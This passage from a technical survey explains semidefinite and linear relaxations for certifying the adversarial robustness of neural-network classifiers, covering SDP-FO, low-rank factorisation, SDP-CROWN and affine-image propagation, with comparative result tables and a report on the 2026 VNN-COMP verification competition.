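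These results are very good, but the problems tested were very easy. With two inputs, ten neurons in one layer divide the plane into at most 56 regions, and a computer can check each with a small linear program. Problems with two inputs also have little of the high-dimensional coupling that makes image classifiers hard to verify. The weights were random, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation remains exact so often on larger, trained networks.

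This is difficult to test with standard solvers. In a separate timing test, Zhang and colleagues used toy networks with k inputs and k hidden layers of k neurons. At k = 11 (only 121 hidden neurons), the interior-point solver ran out of memory on the doubly non-negative program.

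## Can the relaxation be solved for networks of practical size?

According to Chiu and colleagues, the full semidefinite relaxation cannot practically be solved for networks with more than about ten thousand neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware of 2025. Some researchers try to solve the same relaxation with less time and memory. Others derive a single inequality from it and use that inequality in a method that needs less computation. The second approach has worked on a network of about 65,000 neurons, but only for ball-shaped input sets.

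### How the cost grows

The moment matrix P has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, plus one extra row. Doubling the number of rows quadruples the number of entries and, at the cubic rate Zhang and colleagues give for interior-point methods, makes each iteration take eight times as long.

The largest network in the tests by Chiu and colleagues has 3,072 inputs and 62,464 hidden neurons. Its matrix P would have 2.1 billion distinct entries, and storing it once in double precision would take 17 gigabytes. P would have 65,537 rows, compared with 885 in the earlier example (784 pixels and 100 hidden neurons), so each iteration would take about 400,000 times as long. If an iteration took one second on the small network, it would take nearly five days on the large one. The solver needs many iterations for each program, and a classifier with ten classes needs nine programs per image.

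### One matrix for each pair of layers

Most entries of P are constrained only by the requirement that P be positive semidefinite. These include the products between distant layers, because a neuron's complementarity equality contains only its own output and the outputs of the previous layer. Batten and colleagues therefore replaced P with a chain of smaller matrices, one for each pair of adjacent layers. Each must be positive semidefinite, and neighbouring matrices must agree on the entries for the layer they share.

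Constraining only the small matrices, instead of the whole of P, loses no tightness. Each small matrix can be read as the means and second moments of normally distributed random values for two layers. Two matrices that agree on a shared layer give it the same distribution, so we can draw that layer first and then draw the layers on either side independently, given its values. This gives a joint distribution for all three layers, whose moment matrix is positive semidefinite and contains the entries of both small matrices. Repeating this step along the chain of layers fills in the whole of P.

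The argument fails if a constraint needs a product between distant layers, as happens after the removal of always-on neurons.

For a network with 784 pixels and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons, P has 1,685 rows. Decomposition replaces it with one matrix of 885 rows and eight of 201. If solving time grows with the cube of the number of rows, this cuts the time to about a sixth, and the matrix that contains the pixels accounts for over 90% of the remaining time. The saving is smaller in practice because the solver must also enforce about 41,000 equations that make neighbouring matrices agree on the entries they share. Decomposition helps most with deep, narrow networks and does little for a wide layer or a large image.

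### Replacing the matrix constraint with an eigenvalue

Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, work on the dual and avoid storing a large matrix. Their method is called SDP-FO in the earlier comparison with Beta-CROWN.

In the dual, a choice of multipliers proves that an output z is at most d if the remainder R = vᵀMv is never negative, which requires M to be positive semidefinite. Suppose M narrowly fails this test because its smallest eigenvalue is −μ. Then R can be negative, but never below −μ‖v‖². Interval bounds limit every entry of v, so they also limit ‖v‖² to some number T. This gives

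z ≤ d + μT.

Every choice of multipliers with the right signs now proves something, and the matrix constraint has become a penalty on the smallest eigenvalue.

The earlier certificate for one neuron on [−1, 1] proved z ≤ 1. If we keep its multipliers but claim d = 0.9, the matrix M has the rows (0.4, 0, −½), (0, ½, −½) and (−½, −½, 1), and its smallest eigenvalue is −0.0372. Since ‖v‖² = 1 + y² + z² is at most 3, the corrected bound is 0.9 + 3 × 0.0372 = 1.012. This bound is valid and only slightly loose, even though the original claim was false.

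A computer can find the smallest eigenvalue of M using only products of M with vectors. The entries of M come from the weight matrices, so each product takes about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass through the network. Memory therefore grows with the number of neurons instead of its square. The eigenvector describes a false point that the multipliers fail to exclude, and the amount by which this point violates each constraint gives the gradient for improving them. The method is called *first-order* because it takes repeated small steps along this gradient.

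The penalty weakens the bound in large networks, where T is large. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1, T can be 785 before we count any hidden neuron, so an eigenvalue of −0.001 worsens the bound by almost 0.8. Rescaling the variables reduces this loss, but the steps still have to bring the eigenvalue very close to zero. The last eigenvalue also has to be computed accurately, because the usual iterative methods approach the smallest eigenvalue from above, and stopping them early would make the correction too small and the bound unsound.

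### Low-rank factorisation

Any positive semidefinite matrix P can be written as YYᵀ. Solving for a Y with only a small number p of columns keeps P positive semidefinite and leaves far fewer unknowns. For a network with 784 input pixels and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, P has 485,605 distinct entries, while a Y with ten columns has 9,850. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2023) applied this idea, the *Burer–Monteiro factorisation*, to the standard relaxation.

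The rows of Y are the vectors **e**, **y** and **z** from the geometric picture, restricted to p dimensions. When p = 1, they all lie on one line, and the problem is the original nonconvex one. A larger p gives the vectors more directions to move in, so a local search can get past points where it would otherwise be stuck.

For example, let y range over [−1, 2] and maximise z₁ + z₂, where z₁ = max(0, y) and z₂ = max(0, −y). The sum is |y|, which has a local maximum of 1 at y = −1 and its true maximum of 2 at y = 2. A solver that starts at −1 stays there, because on a line it can reach 2 only by passing through y = 0, where the sum is zero. In a plane, the vector **y** can rotate around the origin instead. The lifted interval bound allows a vector of height h to have length √(h + 2), and z₁ + z₂ can equal this length, so the objective rises steadily from 1 to 2 as h increases from −1 to 2.

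With p larger than one, the factored problem is still nonconvex, and a local optimum that is not global gives no valid bound. The solver therefore checks its answer by forming the dual matrix from the multipliers at the optimum. If that matrix is positive semidefinite, the optimum is global. Otherwise, an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue gives a direction for improvement, and the solver adds a column to Y and continues. Even when the check fails, the eigenvalue correction turns the multipliers into a valid but weaker bound.

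The check is harder for the doubly non-negative relaxation. Zhang and colleagues point out that the extra constraints on the entries of P usually allow many sets of multipliers at the same optimum, so the solver may return a set that fails the test even though the optimum is global. They therefore search the valid sets for the one whose dual matrix has the largest minimum eigenvalue.

It is less clear how the solving time grows with network size. On their toy networks, Zhang and colleagues found that it grew roughly linearly in the size parameter for the low-rank method and cubically for the interior-point solver. Chiu and colleagues state that both types of method take approximately cubic time.

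In their own comparison, they ran a low-rank solver called BM-Full on the network with 784 pixels and two layers of 100 neurons, allowing changes of Euclidean length up to 1. It verified 53% of 200 test images, and an attack showed that no method could verify more than 54%. The best triangle program verified 9% using the same pre-activation intervals, so the difference is due to the relaxation alone. But BM-Full took about 18 minutes per image. On the next network, with 5,598 neurons including inputs and outputs, BM-Full was too slow to evaluate.

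### One program for all rival classes

The methods so far solve a separate program for each rival class. With 1,000 classes, that means 999 programs per image. Boyer and colleagues instead let the optimiser choose the most dangerous rival. They give each rival class j a variable βⱼ that is 0 or 1, require these variables to add up to 1, and minimise

score of the true class − Σⱼ βⱼ × (score of class j).

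The exact program reaches its minimum when β selects the class with the smallest margin, so its value equals the smallest value among the separate programs. If a lower bound on this value is positive, the image is robust against every rival class.

The objective contains products of β with the outputs of the last hidden layer, so the relaxation adds β to the last matrix in the chain. The condition that βⱼ is 0 or 1 becomes βⱼ² = βⱼ, and the product of any two different β's is zero. McCormick inequalities bound the products of β with the neuron values. Interval bounds can also rule out some classes in advance. If one rival's score is always at least 1 and another's never exceeds 0.5, the second cannot be the highest-scoring rival, so its variable can be removed.

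In the nine-layer example with ten classes, solving one program instead of nine increases the last matrix only from 201 rows to 210. With 1,000 classes and no removals, it grows to 1,200 rows, but by a cubic estimate the total work is still about one three-hundredth of that for 999 separate programs.

Solving one joint program instead of several separate ones can loosen the bound. In the relaxation, β can be a mixture of several classes, and each neuron's complementarity equality then has to hold only on average over the mixture, not separately for each rival. Any solution of a separate program is also feasible in the joint program, with its own βⱼ equal to 1, so without additional cuts the joint bound cannot be higher than the lowest separate bound. Boyer and colleagues add cuts to recover some of the lost tightness, including inequalities that favour the rival with the highest score.

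The formulation makes it practical to handle many classes, but it does not help with wide layers, and the program is still slow to solve unless neurons that are always active are removed first.

### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN*, by Chiu and colleagues, gives up on solving the full relaxation. It starts from linear bound propagation, which works backwards from the margin. At each layer, the margin is at least a weighted sum cᵀz of the layer's outputs plus a constant, and the method has to replace this by a linear function of the pre-activations,

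cᵀz ≥ gᵀy + h.

The usual method replaces each ReLU by one of its lines, which fixes the slopes g and the offset h. It treats the neurons separately, so h has to allow for the worst error at every neuron at once. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but computes a better offset.

To do so, it uses the fact that the whole vector y lies in a ball with centre ŷ and radius ρ. We can derive the new offset with a single multiplier λ > 0. Inside the ball, ‖y − ŷ‖² − ρ² is at most zero, so adding a positive multiple of it can only lower an expression:

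cᵀz − gᵀy ≥ cᵀz − gᵀy + (λ/2)(‖y − ŷ‖² − ρ²).

Now minimise the right-hand side over all y, including points outside the ball. Write y = z − v, where v is the negative part. Since zv = 0, we have y² = z² + v², and each neuron contributes

az + bv + (λ/2)(z² + v²), where a = c − g − λŷ and b = g + λŷ.

If the neuron is on, v is zero and the smallest value is −a²/(2λ) when a is negative and 0 otherwise. If it is off, the same holds with b in place of a. The smallest contribution is therefore −φ²/(2λ), where φ is the smallest of a, b and 0. Adding the contributions and the constant terms gives

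h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖ŷ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ].

Chiu and colleagues derive this formula from the dual of a semidefinite relaxation. The relaxation has a 3 × 3 matrix for each neuron and one constraint that links the squares of all the neurons in the layer. It leaves out the products between different neurons, which make P so large. The multiplier λ is the only new parameter for the layer, while a full matrix for n neurons would have about n²/2 entries. Every λ > 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can optimize λ and the slopes of the lower lines together by gradient steps.

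#### A small network

One of their examples is a network that computes −|x₁ − x₂| on the disc with centre (1, 1) and radius 1. The neurons of its first layer are always on. The second layer has pre-activations q and −q, where q = x₁ − x₂, and the output is −z₁ − z₂. The true minimum is −√2.

Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for both pre-activations, so the triangle's upper lines are z₁ ≤ q/2 + 1 and z₂ ≤ −q/2 + 1. Adding them gives −z₁ − z₂ ≥ −2. SDP-CROWN uses the same slopes, −½ for each neuron. The pre-activations lie in a disc of radius ρ = 2 around zero, and both entries of φ are −½, so the best λ gives h = −ρ‖φ‖ = −2/√2 = −√2, which is the exact answer.

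When the ball is centred at zero, the usual offset is −ρ times the sum of the sizes of the negative slopes, while the new offset is −ρ times the square root of the sum of their squares. For n equal negative slopes, the new offset is smaller in magnitude by a factor of √n. If one slope is much larger in size than the others, the two offsets are almost equal. Chiu and colleagues prove that the new offset is the best possible for any given slopes, but only for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. For other centres and deeper networks, they rely on experiments.

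#### Getting the balls, and why boxes do not benefit

For a deeper layer, the radius is the input radius times the stretch factors ‖W‖ of the weight matrices up to that layer, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two points. The centre should be the layer's actual pre-activation at the centre of the input set. The paper's printed formula multiplies the weight matrices without applying the ReLUs between them, which can put the ball in the wrong place. With one neuron per layer, both weights equal to 1 and inputs between −1.5 and −0.5, the second pre-activation is always 0, but the formula gives the interval [−1.5, −0.5].

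SDP-CROWN suits Euclidean-norm input sets because a ball couples all the neurons through a single constraint, which a box lacks. A ball that encloses the box would need a radius of 2.8 for 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, and this larger set would cancel the gain. The full relaxation can still couple neurons on a box through products such as P[x₁x₂], which SDP-CROWN does not have.

#### Results on large networks

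Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on the first 200 test images of each data set, using one GPU. The table shows verified accuracy and average time per image for five of them. The neuron counts include inputs and outputs. The last column uses only the product of the stretch factors, which limits how fast the margin can change. β-CROWN, the branching verifier, had a search limit of 300 seconds.

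| Network | Neurons | Upper limit from attack | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | Stretch factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 5,598 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 16% (257 s) | 77.5% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,858 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (307 s) | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 3% (193 s) | 33% |
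| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65,546 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% |

Plain α-CROWN took 47 seconds per image on the largest network, so the better offset increases the time by about half. The first row shows how much the simplification loses, since the full relaxation verified 53% on that network.

The comparison with β-CROWN somewhat favors SDP-CROWN. All nine networks were retrained to be *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that a change in the input never produces a larger change in the output, both measured in Euclidean length. The propagated balls stay small in such networks, and even a simple baseline, the product of stretch factors, beats β-CROWN on most of them. SDP-CROWN improves on that baseline by 2.5 to 16.5 percentage points. The retraining also lowers accuracy. The fully connected network classifies only 79% of MNIST digits correctly, which is poor for this data set.

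The same experiments include LipSDP, which also uses quadratic constraints but saves computation by solving a semidefinite program only once per network. The result bounds how fast the network's output can change and is reused for every image. On the small MNIST convolutional network, this took 0.9 hours and raised the verified accuracy from 77.5% to 78.5%. The gain was small, probably because training had already made the simple product nearly tight.

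### Networks without small stretch factors

For ordinary networks, the problem is the shape of the propagated set. Suppose the inputs lie in a disc of radius 1 around zero and two neurons have the pre-activations

y₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂.

The difference y₁ − y₂ is 0.2x₂, so it never exceeds 0.2, and the possible pairs (y₁, y₂) form a thin ellipse along the diagonal. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipse in one whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, here a disc of radius √2, which allows differences of up to 2. This bound is ten times too large, and the factor of ten is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the weight matrix. The error carries over to a later layer that uses the difference of the two neurons.

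*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) keeps the thin ellipse by recording that y equals Wx + b for some x in the previous set. It also optimises the slopes g freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN. Keeping the ellipse leads to a dense matrix condition, which the method replaces with diagonal dominance. It rescales the rows and columns before testing for dominance, and optimises the scaling together with the other multipliers. In a convolutional layer, two inputs interact only if some filter window contains both, so most of the matrix is zero and a GPU can compute the rest quickly.

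The next table gives verified accuracies for Euclidean changes on five networks trained without any limit on their stretch factors. The branching verifiers had 150 seconds per problem.

| Network | Upper limit from attack | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 29.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 2.5% |
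| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 75.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 63.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 53% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 12.5% |

These results are better evidence for semidefinite bounds than the results on the 1-Lipschitz networks, because multiplying stretch factors verified nothing on any of these networks. The baseline is unlikely to be badly configured, since Huan Zhang, who advises the α,β-CROWN team, is a co-author. But the networks are small and convolutional, and the method uses the thin ellipse only for the first layer. Its average time on the CIFAR-10 networks was between 20 and 25 seconds before any branching, compared with about 8 seconds for SDP-CROWN.

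### Cheap bounds with many cases

The main alternative to a tighter relaxation is a loose one combined with branching. Each split on an unstable neuron removes that neuron's relaxation error and can improve the bounds on later neurons. The verifier discards every case with a positive bound and splits the others again until none are left.

Linear bounds suit this search because a GPU can compute them for many cases in parallel. Whether a tighter bound is worthwhile depends on how many splits it saves. If the linear bound becomes positive only after 20 splits on every path, there are about a million final cases. A bound that needs ten splits leaves 1,024, so it can take about a thousand times as long per case and still break even. A bound that saves only two splits can take only four times as long. This helps explain how β-CROWN could beat a much slower semidefinite verifier on box-shaped sets.

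Branching works less well when the input set is large and makes many neurons unstable. On the fully connected MNIST network in the SDP-CROWN tests, branching raised the verified accuracy from α-CROWN's 1.5% to 36%. On the large convolutional MNIST network, it verified no images within the limit of five minutes per image.

The affine-image method branches with semidefinite bounds by keeping the search of α,β-CROWN and replacing only the bound calculation. Each case starts with the multipliers of the case it came from, so a few gradient steps are enough to adapt them. The multipliers for the thin ellipse stay fixed after the first bound, so the term that takes the most computation is computed only once. The resulting bounds remain valid by weak duality. On the MNIST network with ordinary training, branching raised the verified accuracy by 17.5 percentage points and the average time from 10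 to 27 seconds, compared with an average of 109 seconds for β-CROWN.

### The 2026 competition

The yearly verification competition shows which methods work best across many kinds of networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools, which the organisers ran on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earned ten points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one, and the organisers scaled the scores so every benchmark counted equally.

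| Tool | Score, regular track | Properties proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools again combined linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. Vibecheck, a new tool that came second, combines several known techniques, including integer programming and linear bounds with adjustable slopes. None of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions a semidefinite or quadratic relaxation.

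SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then α-CROWN, without branching. It found nearly as many violations as the winner but proved only about a quarter as many properties. Part of the difference is because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and entered fewer benchmarks. Even so, the results are consistent with branching helping mainly with proofs.

The networks are far more varied than those in papers on semidefinite relaxations. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance have 300 neurons each, while the image classifier VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values. There are also residual networks with up to 19 convolutional layers and small vision transformers. In some of the VGG-16 problems, only a single pixel changes, so a large parameter count does not always mean a large input set.

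The competition provides little evidence about SDP-CROWN, however, because most of its robustness benchmarks use boxes, where the ball constraint does not help. The leading tools were also developed for boxes.

Linear bounds with branching still leave some problems on boxes unsolved. One of the new benchmarks is built from six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Before the competition, the benchmark's creator ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Overall, 5% of the runs reached the limit, compared with 14.3% on a wide CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255. The unfinished runs on that network alone add up to more than 16 days of computation.
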